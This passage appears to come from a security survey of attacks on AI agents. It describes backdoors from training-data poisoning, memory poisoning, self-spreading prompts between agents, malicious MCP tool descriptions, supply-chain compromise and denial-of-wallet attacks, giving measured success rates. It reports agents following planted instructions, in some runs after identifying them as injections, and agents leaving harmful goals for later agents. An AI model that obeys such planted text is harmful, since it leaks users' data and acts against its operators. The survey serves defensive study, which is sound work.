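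An attacker can choose a trigger that limits a widely spread backdoor to specific victims. For example, a backdoor triggered by a company's name in a file path could be present in thousands of agents but activate only on that company's computers. Unlike in every attack described in the earlier sections, the attacker would not need to send anything to the victim.

With most other triggers, the attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to something the agent reads. Anyone with the second kind of access could try a prompt injection without poisoning the training data, but poisoning makes the attack more reliable. In the environment poisoning experiments, training the agent on poisoned sessions raised the planted instruction's success rate from 17% to 100% in the tool-use tasks and from 41% to 92% in the web tasks. Poisoning could be worth the extra effort against an agent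 that rarely follows planted instructions, but not against one that is easy to fool.

All of these success rates come from researchers attacking models under their own control. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, which shows that poisoning a model is cheap but not that anyone would have used the poisoned model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to spoil training data, which is evidence of intent rather than success. Real cases would be difficult to count. If a backdoored agent leaked a file after reading a web page, its operator would probably suspect a prompt injection, and an operator who rents the model usually can't check its training data.

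## Attacks that persist in memory or pass between agents

An ordinary prompt injection stops working once the planted text leaves the agent's context. If the agent saves the text or sends it to another agent before then, the attack can continue after the original email or web page is gone.

### How agents remember

A language model's parameters don't change between sessions, so an agent remembers only what its software saves and later puts back in the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides this long-term memory into facts, such as the user's preferences; records of past tasks and their outcomes; and procedures, often called skills, which the agent can load and follow again. Many agents can also search a collection of documents, such as a company's policies, and other people may be able to add files to it.

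*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle with two functions. Let M be the memory before a session and h the record of everything that happens during it. When the session ends, the software updates the memory:

M′ = U(M, h)

When the user next makes a request x, the software selects what to add to the context:

c = R(M′, x)

The benchmark's attacker alters text that the agent reads during one session, then makes no further changes. The altered text is part of h, so U may save it and R may return it in later sessions.

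Dash and colleagues identify four ways text gets into an agent's memory. The agent may carry out an explicit instruction to save something, apply a standing rule to save whatever seems useful, summarize a long session to free space in its context, or turn a completed task into a skill. Only the first requires text that looks like an instruction. In the other three, the model chooses what to save, so an attacker can succeed with a false statement that looks like ordinary information.

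Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories, and *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested three methods. The simplest puts all the memories in the context, as ChatGPT does. Another converts each memory and the user's request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves a fixed number of memories whose embeddings are closest to the request's. In the third, a separate model picks the memories that seem relevant.

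### Four stages and their product

For planted text to do harm later, the agent has to save it, the memory has to keep it, a later request has to retrieve it, and the agent has to act on it. Each stage's success rate is a share of the cases that got through the stage before, so the chance of harm on one later request is the product:

written × kept × retrieved × acted on

Suppose, for illustration, that the four rates are 60%, 90%, 50% and 40%. Their product, the attack's overall success rate, is 10.8%. Someone who saw only the first rate would think the attack worked more than five times as often as it does.

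The product describes a single request, but a saved memory can affect many. In this example, text kept in memory has a 20% chance of affecting each relevant request. If those chances are independent, the probability that it affects at least one of ten such requests is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The text has a 54% chance of being in memory at all, so the overall chance is about 48%. Repeated attempts by an attacker would have the same effect, but here the repetition comes from the user's own requests.

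An attack on an agent's memory can succeed much more often at one stage than overall. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack called InjecMEM succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the poisoned memory, but only 35.6% of the time overall. The attack must therefore have passed the earlier stages about 46% of the time.

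Most experiments test a planted memory within a few sessions, so they provide little evidence about the second stage, how long a memory keeps the text. Months of summarizing and merging could remove the text or strengthen it. Lin and colleagues point out that an entry the software condenses into a general lesson may come up more often and seem more authoritative. In one experiment they describe, agents sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

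### The first attacks on memory

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed that an attacker who can add entries to an agent's memory or document collection can give the agent a backdoor without training its model. The method searches for a trigger that makes any request containing it closely match the poisoned entries. It outperformed four earlier methods on three agents. According to Lin and colleagues, it succeeded at least 80% of the time with poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of the collection. The attack works only if a later request contains the trigger.

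MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2025), needs no such access. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the attacker only sends the agent queries, which lead it through intermediate steps until it writes a malicious record to its memory. A later query that mentions the right term retrieves the record. The attack matters mostly for agents whose users share one memory, since otherwise attackers would affect only their own agents.

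### One model in two agents

Dash and colleagues studied an even weaker attacker in 2026. It has no account with the agent, does not know which model the agent uses and cannot read its memory, but can put text in a web page, document, email or tool result that the agent will read. They built a benchmark of 3,240 such cases, MPBench, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B.

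After the first session, a judge model checked whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction. The user then asked a related question in a new session, and the judge checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction. The paper's attack success rate covers only the first check.

| Stage | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Written to memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| Reflected in the later response, if written | 17.4% | 64.7% |
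| Both (calculated for each kind of attack, then averaged) | 5% | 43% |

HERMES looks about twice as vulnerable as OpenClaw on the first measure, but about eight times as vulnerable when the measure includes both stages. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come mainly from the surrounding software. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its saved memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

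Measuring only one stage can also exaggerate the differences between attacks. On OpenClaw, instructions that took effect when the user agreed to something got into memory 67.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for plain save commands. But once they were saved, the agent acted on only 13.8% of the first kind and 44.2% of the second. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives 9.4% and 8.1%, so the two attacks succeeded about equally often overall.

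The rates could be quite different with another model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted data instead of having the agent fetch it, which is a cleaner setup than most real systems have.

### False memories in six leading models

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the writing, retrieval and use of memories separately in six models from 2026. Their attacker could alter only a document that the user gave to the assistant. The attacker tried to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants files handled in a certain way.

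The table covers goals that required an agent to take an action, in the version where the model saved its own memories. The later requests were on a topic related to the planted memory.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
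| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The products are only rough estimates, because multiplying averages is only accurate if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. When Pulipaka and colleagues linked the stages, the overall rates ranged from 3% to 66%, so the highest products are probably too high. One likely reason is that the goals that were easy to plant weren't always the ones agents acted on. In every model, data theft was one of the two hardest kinds of goal to plant, but once it was in the context, the model acted on it more often than on any other kind.

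Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low overall rate almost entirely because it rarely saved the false memory in the first stage. When the memory was already there, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time. An agent that switched to Sonnet but kept memories written by a model that saves false memories more often could therefore lose much of this protection.

Planted memories did much less harm when the later request was on another topic. The overall rates for actions were then 0% to 5%. This depended partly on the retrieval method. When a separate model picked the relevant memories, it returned the planted one for fewer than 20% of unrelated requests. An embedding search returned it for at least 98% of them, even when it returned only five memories from a store of 40 to 60. This search always returns its five closest matches, and planted instructions about handling files or running tools resemble many of the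 things people ask agents to do.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested systems in which a separate model writes the memories after seeing the user's request and the assistant's answer, but not the document. False memories about actions got through 46.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, about half as often as before. The average rate varied widely with the model that wrote the memories, from 24% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

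The researchers then tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 created the false memory in each. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that real products were vulnerable but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

### Saving an instruction without acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated office. The attacker had put a false rule in the company's document collection, requiring the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which made it easier to get the false rule saved than it would often be in practice. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project email.

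Seven models sent a copy to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 saved the rule in all 40 runs but seemed to disregard it, and never sent the attacker anything.

But the earlier task gave the models no reason to send an email, and GPT-5.4 sent none, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no news to put in it. When Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker on it in 20 of 20 runs. Two other models that had never copied the attacker in 40 earlier runs also did so in the new test, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

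The attack's success also varied with what the agent wrote to memory. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, the attacker received a copy in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory contained a plain instruction, and in none of the other 23, where it contained a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. The numbers are small and this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a saved note should record doubts about its source.

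Leong's study includes two more misleading results of zero leaks. In an early test, no model leaked anything in 210 runs, because the malicious document was missing from the collection. Later, a software bug replaced the saved rule with a meaningless placeholder. GPT-5.1 sent the attacker nothing in ten runs with the bug, and leaked in all ten without it. A test that recorded only the final action would have missed the bug and counted the model as safe.

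In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also require more than storage for an attack to count as successful. The saved instruction must change which tools the agent uses in a later, harmless task, or their order. With GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, malicious memories changed the choice of tool in over 90% of trials and the order in 53% to 69%. Neither change happened with an empty or harmless memory, which is good evidence that the malicious memories were responsible. But the attacker could plant instructions by talking to the agent, so the results mainly show what happens once an instruction has been saved.

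### Why injection defenses miss some of this

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defenses against their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognizable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Another defense, DataFilter, flagged 53% of harmless text but only 23% of attacks.

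Retraining on memory attacks did not solve the problem. The detection rate of a third defense, PIGuard, rose from 38% to 48%, and PromptArmor's fell to 62%. A false address for a company's login page contains no suspicious command, so a filter could catch it only by comparing it with the real address. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking each memory when it is saved and recording where it came from.

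In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, instructing models not to save anything from outside documents protected some models better than others. With the most optimized instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never saved a false memory. Kimi K2.6 saved false memories in 6.2% of attempts to influence its conversations, and in 64.6% after the attacker adapted to the defense.

Blocking access to the memory may not be enough either if the original document is still available. In Leong's tests, removing the tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on most of the open-weight models. But three other models searched the document collection again, found the false rule and followed it in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. An operator cleaning up after an attack therefore has to find the source as well as the saved note.

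### Companies that plant recommendations

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts outside the laboratory to plant promotions in the memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminals. They worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

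The companies hid the prompts behind buttons for summarizing a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers promoted them as a way to get more citations from AI assistants.

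This indirect prompt injection arrives in the user's own message, so an assistant that treats everything its user sends as trusted would have no basis for rejecting it.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they changed an assistant's recommendations. It found that the effect differed between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behavior reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues give some idea of what a successful attempt could do. When a planted preference for a product or brand was already in the context, it influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, in a test where half of the conversations were on unrelated topics.

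A company that plants a recommendation gains even if the assistant mentions its product only slightly more often, provided that enough people click. The user loses no files and sees no strange actions, only advice that seems impartial, so the manipulation could continue for a long time before anyone reported it.

### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. For example, one agent might search the web and send a summary to another that writes to customers. The second agent receives the summary as text in its context, like everything else it reads. It can't ignore all instructions from other agents, because it may receive its work that way.

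When one agent sends a message to another, the second agent may trust the message because it trusts the sender. If the first agent copies an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page into its summary, the second agent receives the attacker's instruction from a source it trusts. Verifying the sender's identity does not prevent this, because the first agent did send the message.

An attack can also do more damage when one agent passes the planted instruction to another. An agent that reads the web may be unable to send email, but the agent that receives its summary may be able to email every customer. An upper bound on the harm therefore has to account for the tools of every agent the planted text could reach.

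Lin and colleagues list shared memory and shared files as further routes. They describe a study in which Das and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful goals in their system prompts. The agents could leave those goals in saved data for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory, some agents used shared files instead. The study shows that these routes work, but because the goals came from the agents' own operators, it does not show that an outsider could start the process with a web page.

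### Prompts that spread themselves

A planted instruction could also tell each agent to pass it on. *ComPromptMized* (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with email assistants. According to Lin and colleagues, each recipient's assistant processed the text and sent it to its own contacts without anyone clicking anything.

Whether such a prompt spreads widely depends on a calculation familiar from epidemics. Let n be the number of other assistants that receive the message from each affected one, and let s be the chance that a recipient passes it on. Each affected assistant then leads on average to

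n × s

more. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1. To take an invented example, suppose each assistant writes to 20 others. If 10% of them pass the message on, the number affected doubles at each step. If only 4% do, each step is smaller than the one before, and a single affected assistant leads to an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, including itself.

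A modest improvement in resistance could therefore stop an outbreak, even though it would hardly help a person whom an attacker targets repeatedly. But the calculation assumes that assistants fail independently. If they all run the same model, a message that works on one will probably work on most of the others.

In a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024), a jailbreak spread among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and all ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5. Real agents use a variety of models and usually communicate with a limited set of contacts, so the simulation shows that such spread is possible but does not predict how fast it would happen.

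### OpenAI's message-board test

Researchers have measured attacks between agents far less than attacks on memory. The memory experiments cover thousands of cases and many models from 2026. For attacks between agents, Cohen and colleagues gave a demonstration, and Gu and colleagues ran a simulation with one model that is now old. OpenAI reports some newer numbers from a test of two of its own models in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

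In this test, an agent had to complete a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged it to do things its user had not asked for, such as revealing private information or approving access for someone who shouldn't have it. The test's designers revised it repeatedly to bring out this behavior, so the results don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

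| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the board | At least 97.5% | At least 97.5% |
| Interacted with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the planted instructions | 52% | 0% |

Sol followed the instructions in about 62% of the samples in which it interacted with the board. Astra improved at both steps, interacting with the board less often and never following the instructions.

OpenAI warns against reading too much into results of zero like these, partly because models sometimes recognize they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, which involved no message board, Astra still caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase, in 3.4% of cases, down from 18.8% for Sol.

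Agents may also look for each other without prompting. On very difficult hacking exercises, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about whether other agents were present and how to contact them. The share was under 4% for Astra, which arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. If an agent looks for messages, an attacker only has to leave one where the agent will find it.

The message-board test covers only messages from strangers, which an agent can safely ignore. When agents work for the same user inside one harness, some of the messages between them are legitimate instructions. OpenAI saw such agents communicating in its internal testing but has not yet measured how often this happens.

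## Misused tools, malicious tools and software suppliers

Planted text usually does harm by getting an agent to use a tool, whether the text arrives in an email, a saved memory or a message from another agent. Sometimes the tool itself is the problem. Published lists of risks don't always separate these cases. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its rankings of software risks, lists tool misuse and supply-chain weaknesses separately for agents. But according to Microsoft's summary, the tool misuse entry covers "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". That groups an agent using a legitimate tool badly with a tool returning an attacker's text. These problems have different causes, and a company has to look for them in different ways.

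| Case | What the attacker controls | What is wrong with the tool | Main way to assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused tool | Text the agent reads | Nothing | Permission review |
| Malicious tool | The tool's description or output | It carries instructions for the model | Trials in a sandbox |
| Flawed tool | Text that influences what the model sends to the tool | An ordinary programming error | Software testing |
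| Compromised supplier | A package, extension or skill | Someone has replaced it | Provenance checks |

### The confused deputy

An agent that misuses a sound tool is acting as a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term and describes an accident on a computer that many customers shared. The computer had a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

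The obvious fixes don't work well. Blocking the compiler from writing any user's output to its own directory would stop people who have a legitimate reason to put files there. Blocking writes only to the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the operators later gave the compiler an extra permission. Similarly, adding a tool can make an agent unsafe even if nothing else about the agent changes.

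Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

An airline's customer service agent closely resembles the compiler, because a customer makes the request and the agent has the airline's authority to issue refunds. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger borrows the user's authority instead.

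Capabilities are harder to apply to agents. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could have attached the right authority to each. A language model generates a tool call from everything in its context, and the harness can't reliably tell whose words led to it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't affect trusted results. A useful email assistant can hardly meet that standard in full, because a stranger's message has to affect the reply.

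### How permissions set the worst case

David C proposed an upper bound on the harm an agent can do, which assumes that the attacker chooses every tool call. A permission review works out this bound. For an email assistant, the bound changes with each tool added.

| Tools | Worst case if a stranger chooses every call |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | A false or incomplete answer |
| Search the mailbox and send mail | The stranger gets private mail and writes to others in the user's name |
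| Search the mailbox and fetch web pages | Private mail leaves in a request to the stranger's server |
| Search the mailbox and run commands | The stranger can do whatever the agent's account on that computer can do |

The first row holds only if displaying the answer doesn't contact an outside server, which was the weakness in EchoLeak.

Let W(A) be everything an attacker could do with a set of tools A, using any sequence of calls. Adding a second set B gives

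W(A ∪ B) ⊇ W(A) ∪ W(B)

The worst case for an agent with two tools includes the worst case for each tool alone, and is often worse. For example, an agent that can only search a mailbox or only fetch web pages cannot send private mail to a stranger, but an agent that can do both can.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a post from the maintainers of a widely used standard for connecting tools, makes the same point using programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". These are the three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox supplies the first two by itself, since it holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone. Any tool that can send data out adds the third.

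Reviewing combinations of tools one at a time quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs, and some attacks need three or more tools. It is easier to mark which of the three abilities each tool has and check whether any session has all three.

A permission review shows which harms are possible, but testers still need the attack success rate to estimate how often they would happen. The review also relies on each tool doing only what its documentation describes, which malicious or flawed tools do not.

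### The Model Context Protocol

Most agents now get at least some of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that developers would not have to write separate code to connect each agent to each service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's computer or over the internet. When an agent connects, the server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The harness puts this list into the model's context, and later adds the results of any calls.

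Whoever runs the server can therefore write to the context through both tool descriptions and tool results. Results arrive only after the agent has called a tool, but descriptions arrive before it starts work, even if it never uses the tool. An attacker who writes a tool description can be almost sure that the model will read it, whereas text planted on a web page is read only if the agent visits the page.

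*TRUSTDESC* (2026), a paper on preventing such attacks, notes that the model can't see a tool's code and relies entirely on the description when it selects a tool. Because the model can't check the description against the code, descriptions are much more dangerous than ordinary documentation, which a conventional program never reads when it calls another program. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) finds no equivalent of this attack in traditional software.

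### The Invariant Labs demonstration

The security company Invariant Labs made the problem widely known in April 2025 with its *MCP Security Notification*. In it, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe connecting Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to the model.

Cursor treated the description as trustworthy. It read a settings file and a private key for logging in to other computers, then sent both to the malicious server. Such settings files often contain credentials for other services, so a single leak could expose several more accounts. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the approval window didn't show all the data the call would send.

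In another experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected a trusted email tool alongside the malicious one. The malicious tool's description made Cursor send every email through the trusted tool to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. Cursor didn't need to call the malicious tool, so a user who checked the list of tools it had used would have seen only the trusted one.

They also warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it. They recommended pinning, in which the harness stores a fingerprint of the approved version and checks later versions against it. Pinning detects later changes, but not a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

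The experiments used one agent and no success rates were reported, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

### How often poisoned tools work

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) provide the broadest measurement of tool poisoning so far. They gave agents an ordinary task, legitimate tools and a folder containing a fake secret, and also connected them to a malicious server. They tried 45 attack scenarios on every combination of 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build a harness. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, which served as a baseline. Of the 9,720 combinations of scenario, model and framework, 9,215 produced a usable result.

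| What counts as success | Runs | Share of usable runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a harmful step | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| The attacker's address received a request | 742 | 8.1% |
| The attacker's address received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The paper's headline rate of 22.9% includes 290 runs in which the agent only read a file it should not have read. The stricter counts are probably too low, because in 1,067 runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but lacked the working network function a real attacker's tool would have had.

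The choice of model mattered most. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any framework that deliberately checked tool descriptions. The other three frameworks differed for unrelated reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call the attacker wanted, and smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code.

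For some models, the rate varied more between frameworks than the averages over all the models suggest. For Llama 4 Maverick, it varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, so a developer can't assume that a model's average applies to a particular product. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model pointed out the prompt injection and then followed the injected instructions anyway, so testers need to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote about the attack.

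This static test used the same attacks, based on published techniques, against every model, so the best results may partly reflect the models' familiarity with them.

Scanning descriptions for suspicious text helped only partly. A simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name, as good documentation often does.

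### Who is responsible for checking

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five security reports with four organizations, and all four rejected them. The MCP developers replied that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other service.

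Each answer is reasonable, since a library can't know which servers its users have good reason to trust. But together, the answers leave whoever installs the server to check it, and that person may see only a short summary of what the model will read.

MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only, but the maintainers stress that these labels are hints, and that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. The internet company Akamai credits the July 2026 version of the protocol with removing several older risks, including weak authentication and session hijacking, but a server that passes every identity check can still supply a malicious tool description.

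The most informative way to assess a malicious tool is to test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake secrets and no access to real accounts. The test should use the same model, framework and servers as the real product, and record both the agent's calls and what the receiving systems get.

### Flaws that model-written input can reach

A non-malicious tool with an accurate description can still contain a programming error. In an agent, the model writes the tool's input, so anyone who can influence the model may be able to trigger the error. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of code. The surrounding software must check the model's output before running it.

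In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two serious flaws in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source agent framework, after repairing both.

CVE-2026-26030 was a code injection flaw, in which software runs data as if it were part of a program. It affected Python agents that used one of Microsoft Semantic Kernel's search features with its default settings. The framework inserted text from the model into code, and its filter for dangerous code was incomplete, so someone who could influence the agent's input could run their own programs on the computer hosting the agent. The flaw's entry in the public register of software flaws, CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes it by allowing only a short list of safe operations.

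CVE-2026-25592 is a vulnerability in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, which can run model-written code in a cloud sandbox. The developers accidentally let the model call a function that copied files from the sandbox to the host computer without checking where it put them. An attacker could use it to place a file on the host and eventually take control of the machine. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added checks on file locations. Versions of the .NET SDK before 1.71.0 are vulnerable.

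A permission review based only on what tools are for would miss both flaws. A reviewer would have listed a hotel search as harmless and a sandbox as a safeguard, but either could have given an attacker control of the computer.

They are also easier to repair than prompt injection because, like SQL injection, they are flaws in ordinary software.

Other frameworks have had similar problems. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks that let attackers run code. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers could use untrusted web content to exploit a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building prototype agents.

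Testers can look for such flaws without a model by sending hostile input directly to each tool. This is more reliable than waiting for a model to produce the input, and easier to repeat after a repair. Microsoft advises treating any input the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Testers should also compare the tools the model can call with the ones the developers meant to provide, which could have caught the second flaw.

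### The Cline incident

Suppliers often update agents and their add-ons, and each update lets them change what runs on the user's computer. A thief who obtains a supplier's credentials can do the same. In February 2026, a thief obtained the credentials of Cline, which makes a coding agent. The details below come from Cline's *Post-mortem*.

On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of software packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking for it. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Its code editor extensions, which it distributes separately, were unaffected.

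The cause was itself an AI agent, Claude, which Cline had set up in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that people submit on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it, so a prompt injection in a report could take control of the agent. The agent's listed permissions didn't let it change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that prepared new releases, which had access to the publishing credentials. Someone who reviewed only the listed permissions would have missed this connection. Cline concludes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

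The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, and Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on February 9. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began canceling credentials, but deleted the wrong npm credential. The management page showed no active credentials, so the mistake went unnoticed for eight days.

Cline has an interest in understating the damage, but its account includes several embarrassing details, and outsiders can check its main claim. The company compared the altered package with the previous one and found that only a settings file had changed. It describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. That may understate the risk, since The Hacker News describes OpenClaw as an autonomous agent, and people who never chose to install one are unlikely to have thought about its permissions. Even so, the thief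 could have published far more harmful software.

Attacks on software suppliers can spread quickly. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. By the end of the day, the team had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The attack was not limited to AI software, but agents depend on the same public libraries.

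Provenance checks are the main way to assess this risk. Cline now publishes a signed record linking each release to a specific version of its source code and run of its release process. A user who checks the record could detect a package published with a stolen credential. The record would be less help if an attacker had altered the release process itself, because it would still be accurate even though the process was no longer safe. Users who check provenance therefore still need to try a new version in a sandbox before using it with real data.

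### Running up the bill

An attacker can also harm an agent's operator by wasting money or computing time. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the agent keeps working at the operator's expense. The attack threatens availability because the agent may run out of budget before it finishes its real tasks.

Agents are vulnerable because the model usually processes the whole context again at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, work out how quickly this adds up. Let P be the number of tokens in the first context, T the number that each tool result adds, and N the number of model calls. The total number of input tokens is

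N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With a first context of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and twenty calls process 230,000, about three and a half times as many. An attacker who controls a tool's results can make them longer or give the agent a reason to make more calls. Harmless results also lengthen the context, so a growing context isn't evidence of an attack.

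In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 69 attacked sessions for which they could calculate a price cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. Nine ordinary sessions cost no more than 2.5 cents each, but they involved a different task. In sessions of exactly four calls, two of the attacks raised the cost by only 19% to 31%, and a third hardly raised it. Most of the expense therefore seems to come from prolonging the session. At a few dollars each, 10,000 such sessions a day would cost an operator tens of thousands of dollars daily.

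*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes attacks that the user may not notice, because the agent still completes its task correctly after making many unnecessary tool calls. A malicious add-on can do something similar. *Clawdrain* (2026) studied malicious skills for OpenClaw, and Zhang and colleagues report that one such skill multiplied token use by six or seven in realistic conditions.

Software flaws can exhaust resources too. Zhang and colleagues cite a study called AgentDoS, which found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

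In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list three ways token consumption can grow: material that stays in the context, very large tool results, and errors that make the agent retry repeatedly. They tested a limit on total tokens across all model calls, which caps the loss whatever the cause. But the agent stops work when it reaches the limit, so an attacker can still prevent the user from getting an answer. The operator has to decide whether excess token use or an unanswered request is the greater loss.

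Few MCP projects include limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 randomly chosen public projects and found a relevant safeguard in only 17, one of which limited cost. But the projects were mostly servers and connecting software, and they argue that the limit belongs in the application that runs the agent. The audit therefore doesn't show how many finished agents lack such a limit.

Testers can connect an agent in a sandbox to a tool that returns oversized or never-ending results and measure the most the agent can spend on one task. A spending limit should take effect before the next model call, since a warning on the monthly bill comes too late. Testers should also run long, legitimate tasks, because a limit low enough to stop every attack may interrupt them.

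## Attacks that need physical objects, and which of them still matter

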